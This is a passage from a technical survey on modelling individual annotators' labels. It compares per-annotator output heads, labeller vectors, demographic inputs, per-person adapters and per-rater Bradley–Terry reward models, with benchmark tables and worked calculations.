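A model can therefore have three targets: the amount of disagreement, the distribution of labels, and each annotator's label. The individual labels determine the distribution, and the distribution determines the variance, but the reverse does not hold in either case. Predicting C and D matches the distribution and the variance exactly but gets every individual label wrong. The last two predictions have the same variance but opposite majorities.

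Soft labels are enough for the first two targets, so separate heads have to justify their extra parameters on the third.

### Posts between hateful and offensive

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, a study from June 2026, compares three ways of training BERT on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowd workers. One model is trained on the majority vote and another on soft labels. The third has 106 heads, one for each worker with at least 50 training posts. At test time, the study averages the probabilities from all 106 heads and takes the most likely class.

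Labellers disagreed on 950 test posts, about half of the total. In 42.6% of these, the split was between "hateful" and "offensive", which is moderately more than the third expected if two-to-one splits were spread evenly across the three pairs of classes. The table shows accuracy against the majority label, in percent.

| Test posts | Majority vote | Soft labels | 106 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.1 | 69.1 | 68.8 |
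| Unanimous | 80.1 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| Divided | 57.9 | 57.7 | 54.5 |
| Divided between "hateful" and "offensive" | 59.5 | 60.5 | 55.3 |
| Divided, majority "hateful" | 74.3 | 73.0 | 76.0 |
| Divided, majority "offensive" | 45.4 | 46.2 | 24.5 |

Compared with the majority-vote model, the heads gained 2.5 points on unanimous posts and lost 3.4 on divided ones. The loss came from posts whose majority label was "offensive", where accuracy almost halved. The study doesn't give the accuracy on divided posts whose majority label was "normal", but the other figures imply that it rose from about 57% to 71%. So the averaged heads seem to have predicted the middle class, "offensive", less often, rather than being worse at disputed posts in general.

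The study concludes that no change in training can recover the information that majority voting discards, and that projects should instead change how they collect labels, for example by using a graded scale of harm. The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion about heads, because it never compares a head with its own labeller. The majority of three labels is also an unstable target, as on Gab, so even perfect predictions for the whole crowd would sometimes be scored as wrong.

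The heads did lower the model's confidence when it was wrong about posts on this boundary. The average probability of the chosen class fell from 0.71 with majority-vote training to 0.65 with soft labels and 0.50 with heads. The study presents this as better calibration. But averaging heads that disagree lowers the top probability whether the answer is right or wrong, and the study gives the figure only for errors.

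HateXplain's workers also highlighted the words that led them to their label. Among pairs who split between "hateful" and "offensive", 58.2% shared at least half of the words that either of them had highlighted. On average, pairs with different labels shared 59% of these words, and pairs with the same label shared 57%. Workers who disagreed therefore seem to have reacted to the same words but drawn the line between labels in different places. This is evidence against simple misreading, though it doesn't show that a worker would draw the line in the same place again.

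### A competition scored on distributions

In the Learning with Disagreement shared tasks, teams train on the same data and submit predictions for test examples with hidden labels. The second edition, described in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023), had four datasets about offensive language. It ranked teams by the cross-entropy between the predicted and observed label distributions, so it did not directly reward predicting which annotator gave which label.

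Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (*iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, 2023) entered a BERT model with one head per labeller and came 20th of 30 teams. The table shows cross-entropy, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Labellers | iLab's heads | iLab's ordinary BERT | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit, hate speech | 6 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| ArMIS, sexism in Arabic tweets | 3 | 1.89 | 1.77 | 0.47 |
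| ConvAbuse, abuse of chatbots | 8 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| MD-Agreement, offensive tweets | over 800 | 1.28 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

The official ranking may even flatter the heads, since iLab's official score on MD-Agreement was 0.607, the same as that of their ordinary BERT.

Vitsakis and colleagues had expected poor results on MD-Agreement, where workers gave about 66 labels on average and some gave only one. The poor results on ArMIS surprised them, because all three of its labellers labelled every tweet, which should suit separate heads. The labellers were a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman. Vitsakis and colleagues suspect that 657 training tweets were too few, and that labellers with opposite views pulled the shared encoder in conflicting directions. Results on ArMIS improved when they added a hidden layer.

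But the training may have failed. On HS-Brexit, iLab's official F1 was 55.8, while always giving the most common label scored 84.2. Their ordinary BERT, trained with the same settings, also did badly there. The appendix appears to give a learning rate of $10^{-8}$, about 2,000 times lower than in the HateXplain study. Unless this is a misprint, the networks' weights hardly changed during training. A University at Buffalo team trained a separate model for each labeller and reached 0.295 on HS-Brexit and 0.548 on ArMIS, so modelling labellers separately doesn't prevent good distributions.

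### How the metric picks the winner

Suppose one person in five would call a certain kind of post hateful, and three people label each post. One model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.2, which is correct, and another gives it 0. Two metrics rank them in opposite orders:

| Metric (lower is better) | Model predicting 0.2 | Model predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.50 | 5.5 |
| Manhattan distance | 0.41 | 0.40 |

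The cross-entropy calculation replaces a probability of 0 with $10^{-12}$, as iLab's scoring did, because the logarithm of 0 is infinite. The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and observed shares. If a model makes the same prediction for every post, its average distance is lowest when it predicts the median of the observed shares. Here the median is 0, because 51% of such posts get no "hateful" label. A model that predicts no disagreement therefore scores slightly better on Manhattan distance but much worse on cross-entropy.

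A team can get a distribution from the heads by counting their predicted labels. With three heads, a unanimous prediction gives the other class a probability of 0. If the labellers were split two to one, the cross-entropy is at least 9.2, compared with 0.69 for a 50:50 guess. Averaging the heads' probabilities instead avoids most of this penalty without changing the model.

Scoring individual labels instead rewards a model for predicting agreement, unless it can tell which labellers will object. In the same example, predicting "not hateful" for everybody is wrong 20% of the time. A model that predicts "hateful" for a random fifth of the labellers gets the amount of disagreement right but is wrong 32% of the time.

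### Scoring individual people

The third edition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), scores predictions of label distributions and of individual annotators' labels as separate tasks. Its four datasets cover sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and inference between sentences. The inference dataset uses the labels that Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected.

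For class labels, the individual score is the error rate. For ratings, it is the average distance between the predicted and the true rating, divided by the range of the scale. On the paraphrase scale from −5 to 5, predicting 3 for someone who answered 5 gives an error of 2/10 = 0.2. The table shows the three leading systems and a baseline that always predicts the most frequent label.

| System | Sarcasm (872 labellers) | Irony (506) | Paraphrases (4) | Inference (4) |
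|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Most frequent label | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

The baseline came fifth overall. On irony, only Opt-ICL was significantly better than the baseline, with an error rate of 28.9% against 31.6%, even though the average labeller had given nearly 190 labels.

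None of the nine systems that teams described has a separate head for each labeller. Opt-ICL and DeMeVa prompt large language models with examples of a person's earlier labels. DeMeVa uses ten examples, and Opt-ICL uses as many as possible. In Opt-ICL's own tests, these examples brought large gains, while demographic information added almost nothing.

Twinhter, a BERT-based model that takes the text and information about the labeller as input, ranked first on both datasets that had four labellers. The labellers in these datasets had also explained their labels in writing, and all three leading systems used these explanations. If a system is given a person's explanation for the example it has to label, the input already contains much of the answer. The low error rates on these two datasets may therefore be weak evidence of how well a system can predict a person's label from the text alone.

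The leading systems all derived their distributions from their individual predictions, and the rankings on distributions and individual labels were similar, but there were exceptions. PromotionGo used no information about labellers, trained directly on the Manhattan distance, and tied for first place on the distribution of irony labels. BoN Appetite beat the baseline on that distribution (0.466 against 0.518) but got 41% of the individual labels wrong, ten points more than the baseline.

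*Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) tested heads directly on individual labels. It used a dataset in which crowd workers chose how two sentences relate, for instance as reason or contrast. Each example has ten labels, and the 164 workers gave 448 labels each on average. The table shows how often each model predicted the individual worker's label, in percent.

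| Model | 5 classes | 17 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote classifier, same label for everyone | 44 | 28 |
| Soft-label model, same label for everyone | 46 | 29 |
| One head per worker | 34 | 10 |
| Labeller vectors | 84 | 44 |

The heads did worse than a baseline that assumes everyone agrees. Yung and colleagues suggest that so many diverse labels produced conflicting gradients. With 17 classes, the heads' majority vote matched the workers' majority label only 3% of the time, so the heads had barely learned the task, let alone how workers differ. Labeller vectors predicted individual workers' labels far better, but with 17 classes the soft-label model still predicted the label distributions best.

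### How much disagreement is stable

A head can only learn what its labeller does consistently. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 crowd workers label the same examples twice, two weeks apart. The examples, 50 for each of four tasks, had all caused high disagreement in earlier labelling. The workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and agreed with each other 66.7% of the time.

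These two figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement is stable. Suppose person $j$ answers "yes" to an example with probability $p_j$ each time, independently of earlier answers. Subtracting the average disagreement of two people with themselves from their disagreement with each other gives

$$\big[p_j(1-p_k)+p_k(1-p_j)\big]-\big[p_j(1-p_j)+p_k(1-p_k)\big]=(p_j-p_k)^2$$

The remainder depends only on how far apart their probabilities are. The same approach works with more than two labels. The last column of the table shows the remainder divided by the total disagreement between people.

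| Task | Disagreement with others (%) | Disagreement with oneself (%) | Stable share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 31.7 | 25.6 | 19 |
| Sentiment | 36.4 | 30.8 | 15 |
| Inference between sentences | 41.4 | 27.4 | 34 |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 23.8 | 19.5 | 18 |

On these examples, only about a fifth of the disagreement over offensive language comes from lasting differences between people. That share is largest for inference, which researchers often treat as more objective than offence or sentiment. The estimates are rough because the samples are small and contentious, and they would be too high if workers remembered their first answers.

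Workers' inconsistency also limits how accurate a head can be. If workers gave their usual answer to every offensive-language example 85% of the time, they would repeat themselves 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate, and a perfect head would be right 85% of the time. If they instead tossed a coin on about half of the examples and were certain about the rest, they would repeat themselves just as often, but a perfect head would be right only about 74% of the time. The limit for such examples lies between 74% and 85%.

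Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to sort single examples by the cause of disagreement. They took disagreement between people who were each consistent with themselves as a sign of different views (14.5% of examples), and disagreement both between people and with themselves as a sign that the example was ambiguous or difficult (36.5%). But when two researchers read the examples and judged the causes themselves, they agreed little with each other (kappa between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task), and their judgements did not match the sorting.

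### Who agrees with whom

Some models may get the relations between labellers right even if they miss many individual labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Multi-Annotator Tendency Learning*, propose a measure for this, the difference of inter-annotator consistency (DIC). They compute Cohen's kappa for each pair of labellers on the examples both have labelled and put the results in a matrix $M$. A second matrix $M'$ holds the kappas between the model's predictions for the same people. Then

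$$\text{DIC} = \frac{\lVert M-M' \rVert_F}{\lVert M \rVert_F}$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Lower is better. Suppose A and B have a kappa of 0.8 with each other and 0.2 with C. A model that predicts the same varied labels for all three has a kappa of 1 everywhere and a DIC of 0.77. A model with kappas of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 has a DIC of 0.12.

Zhang and colleagues used DIC, where lower is better, to compare four models on emotion videos labelled by 13 people and street photographs rated by ten people for qualities such as safety. Random labels scored between 0.86 and 0.93, and giving everybody the majority label scored between 0.51 and 0.61. The D-LEMA ensemble was no better than the majority label on three of the six tasks. QuMAB, an earlier model by some of the same researchers, did best, with scores from 0.23 to 0.54. DIC and accuracy can rank models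 differently. For street safety, MaDL was slightly less accurate than D-LEMA (46% against 47%) but had a better DIC (0.29 against 0.36).

As the opening example shows, DIC can be 0, a perfect score, even when every individual prediction is wrong. If a model reverses every yes-or-no label, each pair of labellers agrees exactly as often as before, so the kappas don't change. DIC should therefore be reported with the model's accuracy for each labeller, which Zhang and colleagues recommend for more general reasons.

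DIC can also penalise a good model. Suppose two people have identical views, but each gives an unintended answer 15% of the time on a question where "yes" and "no" are equally common. Their labels agree 74.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.49. Perfect heads would predict each person's usual answer, which is the same for both, so their kappa would be 1 and DIC would count the difference as an error. Drawing each label at random from the head's probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one, would fix this.

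Zhang and colleagues' second measure, behavior alignment explainability (BAE), compares the true kappas with how similar the model's internal features are between labellers, using the layer before the output. It suits models that compute different features for different people. In a network with one linear head per labeller, that layer is part of the shared encoder and its features are the same for every labeller, so BAE would miss the differences between heads.

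### Telling a viewpoint from noise

Good average scores can hide poor predictions for the people who disagree most. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms, including multi-head models, on 46 datasets. Errors were larger for labellers who agreed less with others, as one would expect if models tend to predict what most people say. Some of these labellers may have been careless.

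Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant evidence that annotators who gave fewer labels were harder to predict. But their estimate pools all 15 algorithms, some of which predict only averages rather than individuals' labels, so it doesn't show that a head needs few labels.

A more direct test is to swap the heads. On new examples that divided the labellers, each head should predict its own labeller better than the other heads do, and better than a single label for everyone does. Yung and colleagues ran a version of the single-label comparison on their model with labeller vectors. With five classes, replacing the model's individual predictions with their majority vote cut accuracy from 84% to 50%, so the model had learned something about individual labellers.

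A head could pass this test by learning only how strict its labeller is. Three of the six HS-Brexit labellers were Muslim immigrants. Whenever the two groups completely disagreed about a tweet, the three immigrants labelled it hateful and the other three did not. This is strong evidence of a systematic difference, but a model could reproduce it with one shared ranking of the tweets and a different threshold for each person. A head must outperform such a model before we can conclude that it has learned which content its labeller objects to.

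Having each labeller repeat the same examples would test whether the head has learned a lasting habit. A head trained on the first round may have memorised slips, most of which will not recur in the second. If it has learned the habit, it should predict the second answers better than the first answers do. For the labeller who gives their usual answer 85% of the time, the first answer matches the second in 74.5% of cases, while a head that always predicts the usual answer matches it in 85%.

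A labeller who consistently misread the instructions would pass all these tests. Detecting the misreading requires knowing the labellers' reasons for their labels. Labellers can reconsider those reasons later, as they did for Weber-Genzel and colleagues.

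## Many labellers with few labels each: labeller vectors and reward models

Large crowds rarely supply enough labels to train a separate head for each person. Several studies use a collection of 60,654 sentiment ratings from 1,481 people, or about 41 ratings each. A labeller vector is a list of learned numbers that represents one person. It feeds an output layer shared by all labellers, so most of what the model learns comes from the whole crowd. The same method applies to reward models, which learn from people's choices between two answers and which developers use to train language models.

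### Why a few dozen labels cannot train a head

A head for a yes-or-no question on 768 features has 1,538 parameters, and 41 labels can pin down only a small part of them. To see what happens to the rest, suppose the encoder's features stay fixed and the head learns by plain gradient descent. Each text the person labelled, with features $h_i$, changes the weights for "yes" by a multiple of $h_i$. After training, the weights are

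$$v = v_0 + \sum_i c_i h_i$$

where $v_0$ holds the random starting weights and the numbers $c_i$ depend on the errors during training. Apart from the offset, the score of a new text with features $h$ is then

$$v \cdot h = v_0 \cdot h + \sum_i c_i\,(h_i \cdot h)$$

The sum compares the new text with the 41 texts this person has labelled. If the new text resembles none of them, only the random starting weights are left to determine the output. An output layer trained on everyone's labels can compare the new text with tens of thousands of texts.

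Forty-one labels are still enough to estimate one or two quantities. If a labeller answers "yes" to about half of their texts, the standard error of that share is 0.08, which is small enough to tell a strict labeller from a lenient one.

A new labeller has no head. The existing heads can only predict the labels other labellers would give, and some may do that poorly, like the GoEmotions heads that were trained on few labels.

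### Where the vector enters the network

With a vector $f_j$ for labeller $j$, the prediction becomes

$$p^{(j)} = \text{softmax}\big(\phi(h, f_j)\big)$$

where the function $\phi$ is the same for everyone. Xu and Jurgens write that this design scales to thousands of labellers with few labels each, and they count the difficulty of doing so as an important limitation of separate heads.

The choice of $\phi$ determines which differences between people the model can represent. The simplest choice is addition. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, introduce a model called AART that adds the labeller's vector to the text's features and passes the sum to one shared classification layer. If that layer is linear, with weights $V$ and offsets $b$, the scores are

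$$V(h + f_j) + b = Vh + b + Vf_j$$

The last term does not depend on the text. Each of AART's labeller vectors is as long as the feature vector, with hundreds of numbers, but on a yes-or-no question it only adds one number, the labeller's offset, to the difference between the two scores. The model therefore ranks posts in the same order for every labeller, and only the threshold differs. Suppose a post has a shared score difference of −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38 for "offensive". A labeller with an offset of 1 gets a probability of 0.62, and one with an offset of −1 gets 0.18.

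This lets AART work with few labels per labeller, because a few dozen can be enough to set a threshold. It also means that the model cannot represent two people who object to different kinds of post, whereas separate heads can if they have enough data.

*You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the labeller's vector by a number that depends on both the text and the labeller, then adds it earlier, to the input of the encoder. The encoder's layers then combine the vector with the words, so the same vector can make "negative" more likely for one text and less likely for another.

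They also try a second vector, which has no parameters of its own for each person and records only how often that person uses each label. The model learns one vector per label and averages these over the labels the person gave to other examples. For someone who chose "negative" 60% of the time and "neutral" 40% of the time, the result is 0.6 times the "negative" vector plus 0.4 times the "neutral" one.

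### Keeping rare labellers close to the average

A vector can overfit too, so AART's loss includes a penalty on long vectors. The effect is easiest to see with ratings. Let a person's ratings differ from the shared prediction by $d$ points on average over $n$ examples, and let the model fit an offset $b$ by minimising the squared error plus $\lambda b^2$. The best offset is

$$b = \frac{n}{n+\lambda}\,d$$

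If $\lambda$ is 10 and the person rates one point too high, the offset is 0.33 after five ratings and 0.8 after 40. The model treats a new labeller almost like the average one, then adjusts to the individual as it gets more of their ratings. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and Xu and Jurgens cite a 2018 comparison of labeller models in which it gave the best balance between flexibility and generalisation.

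A penalty that pulled each head towards the average head could give heads the same protection. In the comparison by Mokhberian and colleagues, the heads are trained with cross-entropy alone, so some of the vectors' advantage there may come from their penalty.

AART has another term that uses agreement between people directly. For two labellers $j$ and $k$ who gave a text the same label, the loss is

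$$-\log \frac{e^{-\lVert f_j - f_k\rVert^2/\tau}}{\sum_{m} e^{-\lVert f_j - f_m\rVert^2/\tau}}$$

where $m$ runs over $k$ and the people who disagreed with $j$, and $\tau$ is a constant. Suppose $\tau$ is 1, the squared distance from $j$ to $k$ is 1, and two people who disagreed are at squared distances of 1 and 4. The fraction is 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. Training lowers it by moving $k$ closer and the others away, so someone with few labels can end up near people who label alike.

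### Vectors against heads

Mokhberian and colleagues compared AART with separate heads and with a classifier trained on the majority vote, using tweets labelled for offensiveness, short exchanges labelled for irony, and a set of tweets from a study of racial bias. The table gives two F1 scores. The first is averaged over labellers, so each labeller counts equally. The second pools all labels, so people who labelled a lot dominate it.

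| Dataset | Labellers | Labels each (mean) | Per-labeller F1: vote / heads / vectors | Pooled F1: vote / heads / vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 819 | 60 | 66.8 / 61.9 / 69.7 | 72.0 / 74.2 / 77.4 |
| Irony | 74 | 192 | 58.6 / 57.3 / 59.7 | 60.2 / 66.8 / 66.2 |
| Racial-bias tweets | 334 | 35 | 68.6 / 66.6 / 71.1 | 72.0 / 77.7 / 80.0 |

Heads beat the majority vote on pooled labels in all three datasets but do worse than it when each person counts equally. They evidently improve predictions for prolific labellers and worsen them for the rest. The gap is widest for the offensive tweets, where the number of labels per person varies greatly. On that dataset, heads were 14 percentage points less accurate for the quarter of people with the fewest labels than for the others, compared with six points for vectors.

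On the irony data, where each labeller gave roughly 200 labels, heads scored slightly higher than vectors on pooled F1. They also predicted the amount of disagreement about each exchange slightly better, with a correlation of 0.23 against 0.20. Both differences are within the variation between runs. All three methods predicted the majority label about equally well on every dataset.

To see what the vectors had learned, Mokhberian and colleagues added 16 artificial labellers: eight that always gave the majority label and eight contrarians that always gave a different one. The two groups were far apart in a plot of the vectors, but this does not show that the model predicted the contrarians correctly. On a yes-or-no question with a linear output layer, a large offset can make the model always give a contrarian the rarer answer, which is right whenever the majority chose the more common one.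 Predicting a contrarian correctly on every text would require reversing the ranking of the texts, which no offset can do.

Results on Deng and colleagues' five larger datasets show how much a labeller vector adds to a model that otherwise reads only the text, though they did not compare vectors with heads. The table gives the accuracy of BERT-base on individual labels, in percent. "Own favourite" always predicts each labeller's most frequent label.

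| Dataset | Labellers | Labels each (mean) | Own favourite | Text only | Labeller vector | Label-average vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 819 | 60 | 61.7 | 75.1 | 75.7 | 76.7 | 75.8 |
| GoEmotions, four classes | 82 | 2,361 | 41.3 | 63.0 | 70.0 | 68.5 | 69.9 |
| Funnier of two texts | 1,059 | 133 | 45.7 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 56.7 | 53.9 |
| CommitmentBank, inference | 496 | 24 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
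| Sentiment | 1,481 | 41 | 49.5 | 47.1 | 60.2 | 62.9 | 64.6 |

The gain of 17.5 points on sentiment is by far the largest, and most of it comes from people's habits in using the five-point scale. Always predicting a person's most frequent label beats predicting from the text, and the label-average vector, which contains only those habits, accounts for 15.8 of the 17.5 points. On GoEmotions and humour, the freely learned vector did better than the label average, which suggests more specific differences between people.

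Labeller vectors did not help much when there were few labellers. In three datasets with three to six labellers, adding the vector improved BERT-base by about one point on hate speech and slightly lowered its accuracy on the other two.

*QuMAB* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2025), a model for images and video, gives each labeller both a vector and a separate classifier. Each vector acts as a query in an attention mechanism, selecting which parts of an image or which frames of a video to use. The queries also exchange information with each other before the model applies them to the image, so it can use what it learns about one labeller for others with similar habits.

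An ablation on emotion videos tested the model's components. With only a fixed encoder and one classifier per labeller, average accuracy was 28%. It was 61% with queries and one shared classifier, and 84% with queries and separate classifiers. Removing the exchange between queries lowered the full model's accuracy to 73%. The 28% version also lacks the whole attention module, so its low accuracy can't be attributed to separate classifiers alone.

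These figures are weak evidence about people with few labels, since the video data have 13 labellers with at least 970 labels each. Even after Zhang and colleagues removed 40% of the labels, hundreds remained per person. Accuracy was higher for the people with fewer labels, at 92 to 95% for the ten with about 1,000 and 40 to 61% for the three with more than 5,000. Perhaps the ten labelled easier clips.

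### Can demographic data stand in for labels?

Project teams often know a new labeller's age, gender or education before they have any labels from them. If people in the same group label similarly, a model could use these attributes in place of the missing head or vector.

This will probably be hard, because Prabhakaran and colleagues found only a small gap between White and Black labellers in their agreement with the majority. If the two groups were the same size, that gap would explain about 1% of the variation between people.

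The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group information still helps a model with one head per person. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people, an average of 22 each. They placed a linear layer for each group, such as each age band, between the shared encoder and the heads. As a control, they randomly assigned people to groups of the same sizes.

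The group layers for gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve results, and layers for random groups did just as well. For women, for instance, macro-F1 was 62.2 with heads alone, 62.3 with gender layers and 62.4 with random groups.

A linear group layer followed by a linear head is equivalent to a single linear layer, so adding the group layer cannot let the model represent anything that a head alone could not. It could help only by letting members of a group learn from each other's labels. With only 22 labels per person, there was plenty of room for this to help, but it didn't. The study has no text-only model, so its results don't show whether the 5,002 heads themselves helped.

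Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, asked the same question using a much larger model without a separate head for each person. They trained Llama 3 8B on ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment from 2,614 people. Before each text, the input gave the labeller's demographics (race, age, gender and education), an identity number, both or neither.

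For labellers who also appeared in the training data, demographic attributes improved predictions a little and identity numbers improved them much more. Adding attributes to identity numbers did not improve them further. For new labellers, neither attributes nor identity numbers noticeably improved predictions over the text alone.

A further test explains why attributes helped with known people but not with new ones. The gains were largest for labellers whose combination of attributes was unique in the test set, and there was no consistent gain for people with common combinations. The model was apparently using rare combinations to identify individual labellers, and had learned little about how people of a certain age or education label texts.

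Identity numbers also improved the predicted distribution of ratings, mainly on the texts that people disagreed about most. In contrast, Deng and colleagues' BERT model became eight points less accurate on sentiment when they inserted an identity number into the text. Both studies include the same sentiment data, but Llama 3 8B is about 70 times the size of BERT-base. Orlikowski and colleagues also chose a learning rate for each input format, whereas Deng and colleagues used the same one throughout.

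However, Orlikowski and colleagues point out that in the study by Fleisig and colleagues, demographic information improved predictions, while identity numbers made them worse than predictions from the text alone.

Groups may matter more when the text is about one of them. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, model the relation between the labeller's group and the group a post targets. Their network has a vector and a head for each of four racial groups of labellers, and another vector and head for each of the four as a target. It adds both vectors to the text features $h$, and then adds the outputs of the two heads. For labeller group $a$ and target group $t$, the scores are

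$$g_a(z) + g_t(z) \qquad\text{with}\qquad z = h + W_a e_a + W_t e_t$$

This takes eight heads, while using one head per pair of groups would take 16. The difference grows with the number of groups, and the method also helps with pairs that are rare in the data.

Gupta and colleagues tested their model on hate-speech data with known targets, counting only the predictions for labellers from the targeted group. Its macro-F1 was 0.65, compared with 0.55 for a model given the labeller's group in its input text and 0.49 for one with a head for each target group but no information about labellers. Their model also had the smallest gap in recall between the groups with the highest and lowest recall, at 0.17, compared with 0.23 and 0.29 for the other two.

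The comparison doesn't include a model of individuals, so it doesn't contradict the findings about identity numbers. Two people from the same group always get the same prediction. Gupta and colleagues say that one version captures disagreement within groups because it trains on every member's label rather than one combined label per group. Like any soft label, this preserves how often members disagree but not which members do. Training this way raised macro-F1 from 0.64 to 0.65, which is no more than the variation between runs.

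### A separate adapter for each person

With a large language model, each person can have their own adapter, which has far more parameters than a head. An adapter adds a small trainable correction to the model's original weights, which stay unchanged. In LoRA, a common method, the correction to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

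Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained models to imitate how four people label sentence pairs and explain their labels. They compared a separate adapter for each person with a single adapter trained on all four people's data, with the person's identity number included in the input.

To measure how distinct the imitations were, they trained a classifier to recognise each author from the real labels and explanations, then ran it on groups of model outputs. The table gives the average probability it assigned to the intended author on the inference data, where guessing would give 0.25.

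| Language model | Separate adapters | One shared adapter with identity number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.845 | 0.312 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.909 | 0.256 |

The shared adapter barely distinguished between the four, although it had four times as much training data. Chen and colleagues suggest that it learned an average way of labelling and made little use of the number.

The measure depends heavily on how people write, and the classifier sees many outputs at once. Another language model matched single outputs to the right person only 28 to 30% of the time with separate adapters. The result is therefore compatible with that of Orlikowski and colleagues, whose shared model learned individual rating habits from an identity number. Imitating someone's explanations may take more parameters than learning how they use a scale.

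Each of the four people had also provided hundreds of labels with explanations. Separate adapters need more storage for each additional person and have the same problem with newcomers as heads do. Xu and Jurgens describe a possible compromise in which a second network generates an adapter for each labeller, so the adapters share what that network has learned.

### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry model

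Developers often train language models on comparisons. A person, usually called a rater in this setting, sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. From many such choices, a reward model learns to give every answer a score, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual link between scores and choices is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $R(A)$ and $R(B)$, the probability of choosing A is

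$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training minimises the cross-entropy on the observed choices.

An ordinary reward model has one score per answer for everybody. To model raters separately, let $\varphi(A)$ be a list of features of answer A, such as how detailed or how accurate it is, and give rater $r$ a list of weights $w_r$, one per feature:

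$$R_r(A) = w_r \cdot \varphi(A) \qquad\qquad P_r(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(w_r \cdot (\varphi(A) - \varphi(B))\big)$$

In this model, the head and the labeller vector are the same thing, and a large head differs from a short vector only in the number of features. The weights $w_r$ are a linear head because they map shared features to one rater's score. They are also a vector that represents the rater, and the model takes its inner product with the features in the same way for every rater.

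A vector that is merely added to the features, as in AART, would be useless here. If the output layer has weights $v$, the difference between the two scores is

$$v \cdot (\varphi(A) + f_r) - v \cdot (\varphi(B) + f_r) = v \cdot (\varphi(A) - \varphi(B))$$

and the rater's vector cancels. A strict rater marks both answers down equally, so strictness is visible in ratings but not in comparisons. Xu and Jurgens note more generally that ratings and pairwise preferences capture related but distinct judgements. Much of the gain from vectors on sentiment came from people's use of the scale, and that kind of gain need not carry over to comparisons.

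### Two raters with opposite tastes

Suppose answer A is one unit more detailed than answer B and otherwise equal. One rater gives detail a weight of 2 and another gives it −2, so they choose A with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12. If both make equally many comparisons, the pooled share of choices for A is 0.5, and a pooled reward model learns to give detail a weight of 0. Its average loss per comparison is 0.69, the same as for random guessing. With the correct weight for each rater, the loss is 0.37.

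When one taste is more common, the pooled model gives a higher score to the answer that fits it. If 70% of the raters like detail, the overall share for A is 0.65, which corresponds to a lead of 0.63. The lead is small, but a system that always picks the highest-scoring answer would give everybody the detailed one.

Opposite tastes can also distort what the pooled model learns about qualities on which people agree. Suppose both raters give accuracy a weight of 3. If two answers differ only in accuracy, by one unit, both raters choose the more accurate one with probability 0.95. If the more accurate answer is also more detailed, their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.73. These average 0.86, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.8. A pooled model with no weight on detail would need a weight of 3 on accuracy to fit the first pair and 1.8 to fit the second.

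### Different taste or wrong choices

The second rater's choices have another possible explanation, which corresponds to a confusion layer. There may be one correct reward for everyone, with each rater reversing their choice at a fixed rate $\varepsilon_r$:

$$P_r(A \succ B) = (1 - \varepsilon_r)\,\sigma\big(R(A)-R(B)\big) + \varepsilon_r\,\sigma\big(R(B)-R(A)\big)$$

If detail is worth 2 points, a rater who reverses every choice picks the more detailed answer with probability 0.12, the same as the rater with the opposite taste. Only comparisons that also involve other features can separate these explanations. The table shows this using the probability of choosing A, with shared weights of 2 for detail and 3 for accuracy.

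| Rater | A is more detailed | A is more accurate | A is both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, no errors | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Dislikes detail, no errors | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Reverses every choice | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Reverses 10% of choices | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

A fixed error rate affects every kind of comparison, while a difference of taste affects only some. The last row shows another sign of error, since a rater who reverses 10% of choices never picks either answer with a probability above 0.9, however large the difference between them.

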